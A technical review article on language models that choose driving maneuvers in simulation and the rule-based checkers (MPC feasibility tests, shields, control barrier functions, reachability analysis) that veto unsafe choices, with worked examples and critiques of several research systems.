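# Rule-based safety checkers over language models that choose driving maneuvers

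## How language models choose driving maneuvers and where a checker intervenes

Since 2023, researchers have built driving systems in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses a car's maneuvers, such as keeping its lane, changing to the left lane or slowing down. Ordinary control software then works out the steering and the pedals. Most of this research happens in simulation. Language models sometimes choose maneuvers that end in a crash, so several research groups have put a checker between the model and the car. The checker is a separate program that tests each maneuver and rejects those that fail.

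*Drive Like a Human* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a pickup truck full of traffic cones to illustrate why a language model might help choose driving maneuvers. A human driver recognizes the cones as cargo, but a conventional system may mistake them for road works and brake. Engineers can write a rule for cones on trucks, but they then need another for cones that have fallen onto the road, and other unusual situations will keep arising. Given written descriptions of two photographs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 advised driving on behind the loaded truck and slowing down when cones also lay on the ground. These two hand-picked photographs are weak evidence about traffic in general.

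### One decision on a highway

Fu and colleagues also described a single decision on a simulated highway. The ego vehicle (the car the system drives) is in the rightmost lane and has been following another car for a while. Traffic in the lane to its left is moving faster. A program turns the positions and speeds of the vehicles into sentences. The model receives this description and a list of available maneuvers, which are to accelerate, hold speed, decelerate or change left. It reasons that accelerating could cause a collision with the car ahead, while holding speed and changing left are both safe. It picks the lane change because the left lane offers more room to maneuver and a faster car to follow. Another program translates the answer into a command, the car starts to change lanes, and the process repeats with a new description. If the model accepts images, camera pictures can replace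 or supplement the text.

This scene ran in highway-env, a small open-source simulator used in much of the research. It offers five maneuvers: lane left, lane right, faster, slower and idle. The Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a page of the simulator's documentation, explains that each maneuver only changes the target lane or speed, and built-in controllers then steer and accelerate towards that target. The simulator treats a request for an unavailable maneuver, such as a lane change at the edge of the road, as idle. This very basic check prevents a move into a lane that does not exist, but not into a lane with a truck in it.

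The default road in the Farama Foundation's *Highway* has four lanes and 50 other vehicles. The simulated physics advance 15 times a second, but the driver decides once a second, so a car moving at 25 meters per second covers 25 meters between decisions.

The other cars follow two published formulas, which the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* sets out. The Intelligent Driver Model fixes their acceleration:

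$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(g/d)^2,\qquad g = d_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $d$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The comfortable rates of acceleration and braking are $a$ and $b$, and the exponent $\delta$ is about 4. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches $v_0$. As the gap shrinks towards the desired gap $g$, the last term grows and the car eases off or brakes. With the default values ($d_0$ = 10 meters, $T$ = 1.5 seconds), a car doing 25 meters per second behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 47.5 meters. A second formula, MOBIL, lets a car change lanes only if it gains enough acceleration and does not force the car behind it in the new lane to brake harder than a set limit. Cars that follow these formulas slow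 down for an ego vehicle that cuts in, and they do not brake hard when nothing is in front of them.

City driving requires a more detailed simulator, such as *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which is open source and includes intersections, traffic lights, pedestrians, changeable weather and simulated camera images. Its native commands are steering, throttle and brake, so a language model that chooses maneuvers needs another layer to turn them into those commands. In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026), for example, the language model selects candidates from a set of discrete actions, a world model (a program that predicts how the scene will develop) tests them over a short horizon, and CARLA's Traffic Manager carries out the safest one.

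### Measuring danger, and two ways to test

The most common single measure of danger on the road is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. Its classical form is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 meters behind another and moving 5 meters per second faster, the time to collision is six seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines it more generally as the shortest time until two predicted paths meet under an assumed model of motion, or infinity if they never meet.

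The classical form of time to collision assumes that both vehicles hold their speed, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it can therefore underestimate the risk when one of them brakes or accelerates. If two cars are eight meters apart and both are traveling at 30 meters per second, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car then brakes at 6 meters per second squared and the car behind does not react, they collide after about 1.6 seconds. Time to collision is common in this literature, sometimes as part of the description given to the model and sometimes as the test that a program applies to the model's answer.

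In an open-loop test, researchers score the driving system's choice in a recorded scene, but that choice does not change the recording. Such tests need few resources and are repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. In a closed-loop test, the simulated world responds to the system's choices, so a bad lane change affects what happens next. Some tests combine the two. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle moves freely and gets newly generated camera views, while the other cars replay recorded paths and do not react to it.

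*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a high correlation, 0.90, between scores from NAVSIM, which uses recordings, and scores from Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator. But methods that stayed away from every other car scored well on the recordings and then got stuck in CARLA's live traffic because they did not drive through gaps. A checker that vetoed every maneuver near another vehicle would also score well on recordings.

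### The first agents

In *Drive Like a Human*, GPT-3.5 drove in highway-env by alternating between reasoning and calls to small helper programs. One helper listed the available maneuvers. Others identified the vehicles a lane change would affect and checked whether a given maneuver was safe with respect to them. Each new prompt included the previous decision and its explanation, which discouraged the model from alternately speeding up and slowing down. Fu and colleagues reported that the model completed more than 60% of its drives without training on the task.

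The safety test was a hand-written rule of thumb. The model received its result as one more observation and made the final decision. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) later used this agent as their baseline in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* and criticized the rule for ignoring vehicle dynamics, that is, how quickly a real car can brake or swerve.

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) came from the same Shanghai laboratory a few months later and added a memory. A program writes a description of the scene and searches a database for the most similar earlier ones. GPT-3.5 receives the description, the retrieved cases with their reasoning, and a default instruction: "Your driving intention is to drive safely and avoid collisions." It reasons step by step and ends with a number that stands for one of the five maneuvers. It repeats this every simulated second for 30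 seconds. The memory starts with a handful of human-written examples. After a drive without incident, DiLu stores some of its key decisions. After a crash, the more capable GPT-4 receives the scene description and the faulty reasoning, looks for the error and writes a corrected version for the memory.

During the drive, nothing checked GPT-3.5's answer before the car acted on it, and even with 40 stored cases DiLu crashed in about three runs out of ten. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that DiLu did not eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements made confidently. They also reported that each decision took five to ten seconds, which is workable only because the simulated highway pauses until the program requests the next step.

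### Propose, check, accept or veto

In the highway scene, the model proposes a change to the left lane. Before the command reaches the controllers, a checker program uses the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles to test the proposal against a stated condition, such as whether the ego vehicle can enter the lane and still keep a minimum distance from the cars already there. If the condition holds, the lane change goes ahead. Otherwise, the checker vetoes it and the car needs a different maneuver.

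When the checker rejects a maneuver, systems differ in how they find a replacement. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the model ranks several proposals at the outset, typically three, and the system checks them in order until one passes. Wang and colleagues send the verdict back to the model and ask it to choose again. Both systems keep a fallback for when no proposal passes. This is a prepared action, usually braking in the current lane, that needs no language model. *SANDRA* also uses its fallback when the model answers too late or loses its connection.

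The check can also be part of the software that plans the car's path. In *LA-RL* (2025), a system for highway driving, the language model's decision goes to a planner that repeatedly optimizes the car's path over the next few seconds, under mathematical constraints meant to keep the car out of unsafe states.

The arrangement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some of the actions it tries are dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added a second program, the shield, which enforces a safety rule written in formal logic, both during and after training. The shield can remove unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. They also suggested having the learner give the shield a ranked list of actions,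 from which the shield takes the first safe one. Lin and colleagues' system, SanDRA, uses the same pattern.

A shield must block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that break a rule immediately. A car heading for a cliff, for example, must brake long before the edge. To identify such actions, Alshiekh and colleagues treated safety as a game between the system and its surroundings. From a rough model of how the surroundings can behave, an algorithm works out every state from which the system can stay safe whatever happens next, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to such states. In their example, water can flow into a 100-liter tank at up to two liters a second, and once someone opens the valve it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening whenever the level is above 93 liters.

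Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shield built this way prevents every violation as long as the real surroundings stay within the rough model, and that it forbids no more than it must. Checkers for language models have adopted the idea, and Wang and colleagues call their verifier a shield, but using the name does not make the proof apply. Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shield in advance for a world with a limited number of states, whereas the driving systems of Lin and of Wang check each scene while driving, looking a few seconds ahead.

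The main difference with a language model is that a refusal can be put in words. A shielded learner receives a number, either a penalty for the unsafe action or the reward for the action the shield took instead. It needs no information about the shield. A language model can read a sentence saying that its lane choice would probably lead to a collision, and can then change its answer without retraining. This is usually called reflection, a term that covers both an immediate second try and DiLu's review after a crash. The explanation can contain little detail. Wang and colleagues' system tells the model either that "the verifier is happy" with its lane or that the lane is infeasible and it should reconsider. The model's second answer has to pass the same test as the first.

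### Checkers, critics and instructions

Lin and colleagues compared 21 earlier works by what the language model produces (maneuvers, paths, program code or control signals), whether the system includes a safety check, and whether the result is formally correct, meaning that a mathematical argument guarantees it under stated assumptions. Ten of the 21 have a safety check, but none of the 21 is formally correct. The comparison credits only SanDRA, their own system, with both.

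Lin and colleagues mention hard-coded rules, software that computes danger measures, and a further language model, as in DiLu, as safety checks. Their classification is not entirely consistent, because their comparison lists two systems as having no check even though they describe both as relying on danger measures. It also omits Wang and colleagues' 2023 system, which had a verifier in the loop. SanDRA may well be the first such system to use reachability analysis, which computes all the states a car could get into, but the claim that it is the first framework for safe driving decisions with language models looks too broad.

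An instruction in the prompt is the weakest of these safeguards because nothing enforces it. DiLu's model was instructed to avoid collisions but still collided. Lin and colleagues added three traffic rules to the prompt of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and tested it on 800 recorded urban scenes. The model's first proposals were only slightly more likely to be safe, and the researchers moved the rules into the checker.

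A model critic, such as GPT-4 in DiLu, can detect problems that no rule covers, including a misreading of the scene. But it can make the same sorts of errors as the model it corrects, and DiLu's critic runs only after the drive. A checker in the strict sense uses positions, speeds and a fixed condition, so the model's reasoning doesn't affect the result. This prevents a persuasive argument from getting a bad lane change approved, but it also means the checker rejects a maneuver that its condition forbids even when there is a good argument for it.

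The same rule can be an instruction to the language model or a check applied outside it. In a second system by Wang and colleagues, the model is instructed to compare the time to collision with a threshold before it continues a lane change, and it may get the comparison wrong. A separate module then monitors the hard requirements, and a path planner tests whether the maneuver is feasible before the car moves.

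## Checking a lane choice by whether a motion planner can carry it out

Before a car can change lanes, a motion planner has to find the steering and acceleration that will take it there. If the planner finds none that respect the car's physical limits and keep a safe distance from other traffic, the lane change is probably a bad idea. Wang and colleagues use this as a safety check in the first of their two case studies. GPT-4 chooses a lane, the planner looks for a way to drive in it, and the checker rejects the choice if the planner finds none.

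The planner uses model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, it searches for the sequence of controls over the next few seconds that has the lowest cost without breaking any constraint. The car executes only the first control in the sequence, then the planner solves the problem again from the new position. The planner can accept a higher cost in one respect for a lower cost in another, but it can't break a constraint to lower the cost. If every possible sequence breaks at least one constraint, the problem is infeasible.

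### The lane as a constraint

The test road is a three-lane, one-way highway in highway-env. GPT-4 receives a text description of the nearby cars, with their lanes, relative speeds, times to collision and predicted intentions. It chooses the left, middle or right lane and gives its reasons. Each choice holds for five control steps. The planner sets the speed.

A prediction module supplies the future positions of the other cars. For car $j$ at future step $i$ it gives an interval from $\underline{x}_i^j$ to $\overline{x}_i^j$ along the road, and a similar interval across it. Wang and colleagues assume that the true position always lies inside. The planner then solves

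$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{t+k}}\; -x_{t+k}+\sum_{i=t}^{t+k-1}\lVert u_{i+1}-u_i\rVert_2$$

subject to, at every step $i$ from $t$ to $t+k$,

$$s_{i+1}=f(s_i,u_i),\qquad y_{\inf}\le y_i\le y_{\sup},\qquad \text{Lane}(y_i)=\text{the lane GPT-4 named},$$

$$|x_i-\underline{x}_i^j|\ge L\ \text{ and }\ |x_i-\overline{x}_i^j|\ge L\quad\text{for every car } j \text{ in that lane.}$$

$x$ and $y$ are the ego vehicle's positions along and across the road, $s$ is its full state (position and speed in both directions), and $u$ is the pair of controls, acceleration and steering. The first term of the cost falls as the car travels further along the road by the end of the plan, and the sum penalizes abrupt changes in the controls. The function $f$ is a bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel. It prevents the planner from proposing movements the car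 could not make. The remaining constraints keep the car on the road, in the named lane, and at least $L$ from both ends of each predicted interval.

Wang and colleagues started from a version without the lane constraint, in which the planner picks the lane itself. The distance constraint then applies to the cars in whichever lane the ego vehicle occupies at each step. The solver has to choose a lane number (0, 1 or 2) for every step, along with continuous values for acceleration and steering. Ten steps allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lane sequences, although the car's dynamics rule out most of them. Many optimization methods improve a plan by small adjustments, which does not work for lane numbers because there is nothing between lane 1 and lane 2. Once GPT-4 has named the lane, the solver no longer has to choose it, and the list of cars to avoid no longer depends on the solution. The only discrete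 choice left is a smaller one, whether to stay ahead of each car or behind it.

Wang and colleagues report that the original problem, which does not fix a lane, was often infeasible in practice. But fixing a lane only removes options, so any plan that solves the fixed-lane problem also solves the original. Where the fixed-lane problem had a solution, the solver presumably failed to find an existing solution to the original. A checker that treats solver failure as a sign of danger could therefore signal danger when a feasible plan exists.

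### A worked example

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling in the middle lane at 30 meters per second. The numbers in this example are invented. The vehicle can brake at up to 5 meters per second squared and accelerate at up to 2. The planner computes motion three seconds ahead in one-second steps, $L$ is 10 meters, and we ignore steering.

In the right lane, a car 20 meters ahead is doing between 18 and 22 meters per second. In the left lane, one car is 40 meters ahead at 30 to 34 meters per second, and another is 25 meters behind at 26 to 30. Measured from the ego vehicle's present position, the possibilities are:

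| Seconds from now | Where the ego vehicle can be (m) | Allowed in the right lane (m) | Allowed between the two cars in the left lane (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 to 31 | up to 28, or from 52 | 15 to 60 |
| 2 | 50 to 64 | up to 46, or from 74 | 45 to 90 |
| 3 | 67.5 to 99 | up to 64, or from 96 | 75 to 120 |

After two seconds, the slow car in the right lane will be between 56 and 64 meters. To stay safely behind it, the ego vehicle would have to be at 46 meters or less, but even full braking leaves the ego vehicle at 50. To be safely ahead, it would have to reach 74 meters, but full acceleration takes it only to 64. The planner therefore rejects the right lane as infeasible.

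The left lane has room at every step. The optimal plan is to accelerate at 2 meters per second squared with no change in the controls, which puts the ego vehicle at 99 meters after three seconds. The veto on the right lane applies only to this moment. If the ego vehicle first slowed down in the middle lane, it could move in behind the slow car a few seconds later.

### No collisions in five drives

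Wang and colleagues ran five episodes of 300 control steps each, with a top speed of 40 meters per second. Their system made more than 300 lane decisions, had no collisions and averaged 34.3 meters per second. They compared it with *Drive Like a Human*, after giving that agent the same uncertain predictions and adapting its safety rule to them. *Drive Like a Human* collided in four episodes, around the 30th to 50th step, and a failed call to the language model spoiled the fifth. It averaged 31.9 meters per second.

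The difference is too large to be luck, but it does not establish the collision rate. A system that crashed in 45% of its drives would still complete five in a row without a crash about one time in twenty.

The difference in results cannot be attributed to the checker alone, because the two systems also had different low-level controllers. *Drive Like a Human* uses a PID controller, a simple feedback controller that corrects the difference between a target and the current value but does not plan around other cars. The MPC planner plans around the cars in its lane at every step, whether or not it has just vetoed a choice. Its cost function also rewards covering distance, which probably explains much of the higher speed. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-4's choices the planner vetoed, and they did not test the planner without a language model. With only three lanes, a program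 could solve the fixed-lane problem once for each lane and take the best result, so the experiment does not show what GPT-4 contributed.

A later experiment shows how much the controller matters. In *LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving*, Atsuta, Honda and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o direct different controllers on a congested three-lane road in highway-env. The model received a bird's-eye image, a text description and a passenger's remark, "I'm in a hurry." Each version made 30 drives of 50 simulated seconds from random starting positions. With the simulator's PID controller, 4 of the 30 drives ended without a collision, compared with all 30 with an MPC planner that sent the model no feedback.

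In this experiment, better execution was enough to prevent the collisions. Part of the improvement came from the model no longer controlling speed. With the PID controller, GPT-4o had to issue "faster" or "slower" commands, and the car often hit the one ahead, whereas the MPC planner adjusted the following distance automatically.

Some lane changes were still risky. Under MPC without feedback, 94.8% kept the required distance from the cars ahead and behind in the new lane, and one forced the following car to slow down. Because the simulated traffic yields like this, an unsafe lane change does not always cause a crash. When Atsuta and colleagues removed the instruction about safe distances from the prompt, the share of safe lane changes fell to 74.0% and two of the 30 drives ended in collisions. Their complete system, which also checks that a lane change is feasible before committing to it,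 had no collisions or unsafe lane changes with either prompt.

### Making an infeasible lane change feasible

Wang and colleagues' planner sends GPT-4 only a bare refusal. Atsuta and colleagues object that this can leave the car stuck, with the model proposing one infeasible maneuver after another. Their own planner first tries to move the car into a position from which the lane change would work.

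To do this, it constructs an intermediate problem that keeps the constraints of the current maneuver in force and adds those of the requested maneuver to the cost as penalties. A car keeping its lane therefore continues to do so safely while it adjusts its speed and position for the lane change. In the worked example, the car would slow down in the middle lane until there was room behind the slow car on the right. If the lane change is still infeasible after 50 steps, the planner rejects it, returns to the current maneuver and reports the rejection to the model.

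GPT-4o chose 133 lane changes in the 30 drives with the complete system. The planner assisted seven of them and rejected two. When Atsuta and colleagues switched the assistance off, the planner rejected 17 lane changes and the car covered less distance on average. Many of the rejected lane changes were evidently into a suitable lane but badly timed.

### What a feasible plan proves

A feasible plan proves that the ego vehicle can satisfy the stated constraints over the planning horizon, the few seconds that the plan covers. The proof assumes that the car moves as the dynamics model predicts and that every other car stays inside its predicted interval. Wang and colleagues assumed accurate intervals in a simulator, but a real car would have to estimate them from sensor data. Lin and colleagues, whose checker uses reachable sets, likewise state that their safety guarantee is only as good as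 the predictions of other traffic.

The left lane in the worked example shows how an approved plan can be unsafe if the predicted interval is wrong. The car ahead is predicted to continue at 30 to 34 meters per second. If it is traveling at 32 and makes an emergency stop at 8 meters per second squared, it will be at 100 meters after three seconds. The approved plan puts the ego vehicle at 99 meters by then, so the two would collide. The planner would revise the plan as soon as it had new predictions, but by then the ego vehicle would be going faster with less room to stop.

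A short planning horizon can cause a crash even when every prediction is correct. Suppose the left lane is empty except for a stationary queue 150 meters ahead. The planner approves the lane and accelerates because the ego vehicle will have traveled 99 meters by the end of the three-second horizon. One second later, the planner makes a new plan that ends at 136 meters, still leaving the required 10-meter gap to the queue. Two seconds after the start, the planner can no longer find a feasible plan. The ego vehicle is 86 meters from the queue, traveling at 34 meters per second, and needs about 116 meters to stop.

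The shield from reinforcement learning avoids this by blocking every action that makes a later violation unavoidable. An MPC planner gives the same protection only if its horizon is long enough or if each plan must end in a state from which the car can stay safe. Wang and colleagues include no such end condition and do not say how long their horizon is. Lin and colleagues also plan over a limited horizon, but they require a separate fail-safe plan for what comes after it. Atsuta and colleagues used a one-second horizon in their tests. A car at 30 meters per second travels 30 meters in that time, but needs 90 meters to stop if it brakes at 5 meters per second squared.

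The solver can also miss a plan that exists, and so veto a safe lane, or return a plan that breaks a constraint. Atsuta and colleagues use a quick test that can make the first error because it checks only one candidate. It takes the controls from the previous plan, moves them forward by one step and checks whether they satisfy the constraints of the new maneuver. If they do, the new maneuver is feasible for the steps that the old plan still covers. If they do not, some other plan might still work. Their solver can make the second error. It tries many random variations of the controls and cannot enforce hard constraints, so it adds a large penalty, 100, for each violation. Their results suggest that this usually worked, but a penalty does not rule out violations.

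Finally, a plan can satisfy Wang and colleagues' constraints and still be unsafe, because the formulas have gaps. The distance constraint covers cars in the named lane but not those in the lane the ego vehicle is leaving, although the vehicle is briefly close to both lanes' traffic during a lane change. The formulas also require a distance of $L$ from the two ends of each interval but not from the points between them. If $L$ is 10 meters and another car could be anywhere from 30 to 60 meters ahead, a position of 45 meters satisfies both inequalities and may be exactly where the other car is. The lane constraint has a different problem. It applies from the current step, when a car about to change lanes is still in its old one, so read literally it would rule out every lane change. The simulated car did change lanes, so the program must differ from the printed formulas in at least this respect.

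### Language models that adjust the planner

An MPC planner under a language model is not necessarily a checker. Sha, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *LanguageMPC*, combined the two a couple of months before Wang's group and gave the planner no power to refuse. GPT-3.5 selects a reference path, decides which nearby vehicles are relevant, suggests a range for acceleration and steering, and picks the weights in the planner's cost function. One part of that cost is for safety:

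$$C_{\text{saf}}=w_{\text{saf}}\sum_i (d_i-\hat d_i)^2$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to vehicle $i$ and $\hat d_i$ is the desired distance. Driving too close raises the cost, but better progress along the reference path can offset the increase. The language model also selects the weight $w_{\text{saf}}$, and it can even remove a vehicle from the planner's input. In one of Sha and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 predicts that a left-turning vehicle will wait at an intersection and sets the vehicle's data to zero. If that prediction were wrong, the planner would have no information for avoiding it.

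LanguageMPC still drove better than the same kind of planner with fixed weights. Sha and colleagues tested both in 125 difficult simulated scenes, 25 each for lanes, roundabouts, two kinds of intersection and sudden obstacles. The fixed planner had 13 collisions and LanguageMPC had three, all of them with sudden obstacles. (The text of the paper mentions no collisions, but its results list the three.) At intersections without traffic lights, the adjusted weights and suggested controls eliminated the fixed planner's two collisions, while filtering the vehicles and predicting their paths did not. The car also took longer to reach its target there, 42.2 seconds instead of 30.7. These results are good evidence that a language model can tune a planner, but they don't show whether the planner can catch the model's mistakes.

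Other designs restrict what the model can change. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), each adjustable MPC parameter has a default value and a permitted range. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lets the model choose among five ready-made MPC planners, one each for keeping the lane, changing left, changing right, accelerating and decelerating. In *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026), an MPC planner in the vehicle follows a reference path derived from the model's decisions.

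In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to set the safety limits. The model labels the road surface in the front-camera image as dry, wet or snowy, and also labels the weather, time of day and artificial lighting. A fixed mapping turns these labels into a friction coefficient and a visibility score, which determine how hard the car may brake and steer and how much distance it must keep. An MPC planner then drives within those limits. The system covers lane keeping and car following but not lane choice, and it completed all its trials in CARLA. There is a good reason to adapt the limits, since a fixed limit is either too loose for snow or too strict for dry asphalt, but doing so this way makes the checker depend on the model. A program confirms that each answer contains only permitted labels, but this check would not catch a snowy road labeled "dry".

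### Barrier functions and slack

*LA-RL* also places an MPC planner under a language model, but replaces the plain distance constraint with a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the car ahead, *LA-RL* uses

$$h=|x-x_i|-\alpha v-r$$

which is the gap minus a fixed safety distance $r$ and an allowance $\alpha v$ that grows with speed. A similar function keeps the ego vehicle away from cars beside it. The planner must then satisfy

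$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_k,\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1.$$

The safety margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its current value in one step. With $\gamma=0.2$, a margin of 20 meters can fall to 16 and then to 12.8, so the car has to start slowing its approach well before it reaches the limit. If $h$ starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, $h$ never becomes negative.

*Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Zeng, Li and Sreenath, 2021) shows that a smaller $\gamma$ keeps a system further from the limit but makes the planner more likely to have no solution. *LA-RL* uses a permissive $\gamma$ of 0.8 with steps of 0.2 seconds. This lets a 20-meter margin shrink to 4 meters in a single step, which would require a closing speed of about 80 meters per second. At ordinary speeds the condition starts to matter only in the last few meters,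 so it does little more than a plain distance constraint would.

*LA-RL* then loosens the condition further with slack, an extra variable $\epsilon$ that the solver can choose:

$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_k+\epsilon$$

A negative $\epsilon$ relaxes the constraint, and the cost function penalizes its use. If the current margin is 5 meters, the next margin must be at least 1 meter without slack. With $\epsilon=-3$, it may be −2 meters, which puts the ego vehicle 2 meters inside the safety distance. The printed problem sets no limit on $\epsilon$, so a solution can violate the barrier condition and only incur a penalty. The proof that $h$ stays above zero therefore no longer holds.

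Slack also removes the veto, because the solver can always satisfy the barrier condition by accepting a penalty. A dangerous lane choice therefore produces a plan with a high penalty instead of making the problem infeasible, and *LA-RL* describes no step that reports this penalty to the language model as a refusal. Instead, training discourages dangerous choices through a reward that falls after collisions and when other vehicles are close. The language model is SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters, and reinforcement learning adjusts its last layer.

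Slack is meant to reduce planning failures. In *LA-RL*'s tests, two older systems whose planners have no slack completed 32% and 29% of drives in light traffic, and 0% and 2% in dense traffic. The paper attributes this to planners that braked too late or found no solution. These tests counted an unsolvable planning problem as a failed drive, whereas Wang and colleagues' system responds to one by making a new choice or braking. The older systems also chose maneuvers differently from *LA-RL*'s system, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of slack.

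With slack, *LA-RL* completed 100 of 100 one-minute drives in light traffic, 98 in medium traffic and 84 in dense traffic. It did much better than the alternatives tested, but 16 failures in 100 drives do not fit the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title. In a further test with three harder settings, reducing the penalty on slack made the car drive up to about 1 meter per second faster, but its success rate fell from 97.5% to 90%, from 92.5% to 87.5% and from 80% to 77.5%. These percentages probably come from 40 drives per setting, so the drops would be three, two and one drives. They are in the expected direction but do not establish how large the effect is.

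There are ways to make the problem easier to solve without giving up the safety limit. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) describes a controller with slack in the requirement that the system settle toward its target, while the barrier condition stays hard. Zeng and colleagues relax the barrier condition itself, but by multiplication:

$$h_{k+1}\ge\omega\,(1-\gamma)\,h_k,\qquad \omega\ge 0$$

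The solver can reduce $\omega$ to let the margin shrink faster. Because $\omega$ cannot be negative, the right-hand side never drops below zero for a car that starts out safe, so the plan cannot cross the limit. If no solution exists even with $\omega=0$, no plan keeps the car outside the safety distance, and infeasibility is again a sound reason for a veto. In Zeng and colleagues' simulations with $\gamma=0.05$, this version had a solution throughout, while the two versions with a fixed rate had none even at the start. The guarantee applies only to the planned steps where the condition is imposed. Zeng and colleagues did not prove that a solution will still exist when the planner solves the problem again, leaving this for later work.

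## Checking a maneuver against the movements other traffic could make

An MPC planner approves a lane when it finds one path that satisfies its constraints. The checker in SanDRA, which Lin and colleagues published in October 2025, instead computes all the positions and speeds the ego vehicle could reach while carrying out the proposed maneuver, and removes those that would put it where another vehicle might be. If none remain at some point in the next few seconds, the car has no safe way to carry out the maneuver, and the checker rejects it.

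### From an answer to a formula

As in the earlier systems, the language model receives a text description of the scene. It also receives a list of the available actions, with up to four for speed (KEEP, ACCELERATE, DECELERATE and STOP) and up to three for the lane (FOLLOW-LANE, LEFT-LANE and RIGHT-LANE). If there is no lane to the left, the program leaves LEFT-LANE off the list. The language model reasons step by step and returns a ranked list of pairs of one speed action and one lane action. The answer has a fixed format, so a program can look up the formula for each action without interpreting free text.

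The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a situation develops over time. They consist of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the scene at one moment, and operators that extend these statements over time. $\mathbf{G}$, or "always", means that a statement holds at every time step up to the horizon. $\mathbf{F}$, or "eventually", means that it holds at one or more of those steps. Three of the actions translate as follows:

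| Action | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ACCELERATE | $\mathbf{G}(a > 0.2)$ | At every step, the acceleration is above 0.2 meters per second squared |
| STOP | $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}(\text{in\_standstill})$ | From some step onward, the car stands still |
| LEFT-LANE | $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{G}(\text{in\_lane}(\text{left}))$ | From some step onward, the car is in the left lane |

A car counts as standing still if its speed is within 0.1 meters per second of zero. To translate a pair, the program joins its two formulas with "and". ACCELERATE with FOLLOW-LANE becomes

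$$\mathbf{G}(a > 0.2)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{in\_lane}(\text{current})).$$

Because the horizon is finite, "eventually always" depends only on the last step. A car satisfies the STOP formula exactly when it is standing still at that step, so the checker can veto a maneuver for reasons unrelated to danger. In Lin and colleagues' tests on recorded traffic, the horizon was one second and the strongest braking was 6 meters per second squared, so a car traveling faster than about 6.1 meters per second could not satisfy the formula, even on an empty road.

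The LEFT-LANE formula is lenient by comparison. Lin and colleagues define a car as being in a lane as soon as any part of it overlaps that lane. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane meets this condition after moving 0.85 meters to the side. An approval may therefore cover only the beginning of the lane change, leaving the rest to later checks. In the simulated highway tests, the system made a new decision every fifth of a second.

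KEEP, ACCELERATE and DECELERATE each restrict the acceleration over the whole horizon. Some lane changes work only if the car first brakes to let a gap come alongside and then speeds up to enter it. That maneuver fits none of the three formulas, so the model would have to build it from several decisions in a row.

Lin and colleagues also used the formulas to label recordings of human driving. A program identifies which pair of formulas a recorded car satisfied, and that pair becomes the preferred answer in a training example for the language model.

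### Computing where the car could be

The checker needs to know whether the ego vehicle can satisfy the formula without hitting anything. At each time step $k$, it treats some states of the ego vehicle as forbidden, namely those in which the vehicle would overlap the predicted position of an obstacle. Let $\mathcal{F}_k$ be the set of these states, $h$ the last step and $\varphi$ the formula. The reachable set at step $k$ is then

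$$\mathcal{R}_k(\varphi)=\left\{x_k \;\middle|\; (x_0,\dots,x_h)\ \text{is drivable and satisfies}\ \varphi,\ \text{and}\ x_i\notin\mathcal{F}_i\ \text{for every}\ i\right\}.$$

A state belongs to the set if at least one drivable trajectory passes through it at step $k$, avoids every forbidden state and satisfies the formula. The checker accepts the proposal if the set contains at least one state at every step from 0 to $h$.

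This version applies the formula to the whole trajectory, as *Specification-Compliant Reachability Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles Using On-the-Fly Model Checking* (Lercher and Althoff, 2024) does. Lin and colleagues' printed definition applies it only to the part up to step $k$. Taken literally, their definition would rule out every lane change, because the car is not yet in the new lane at step 0.

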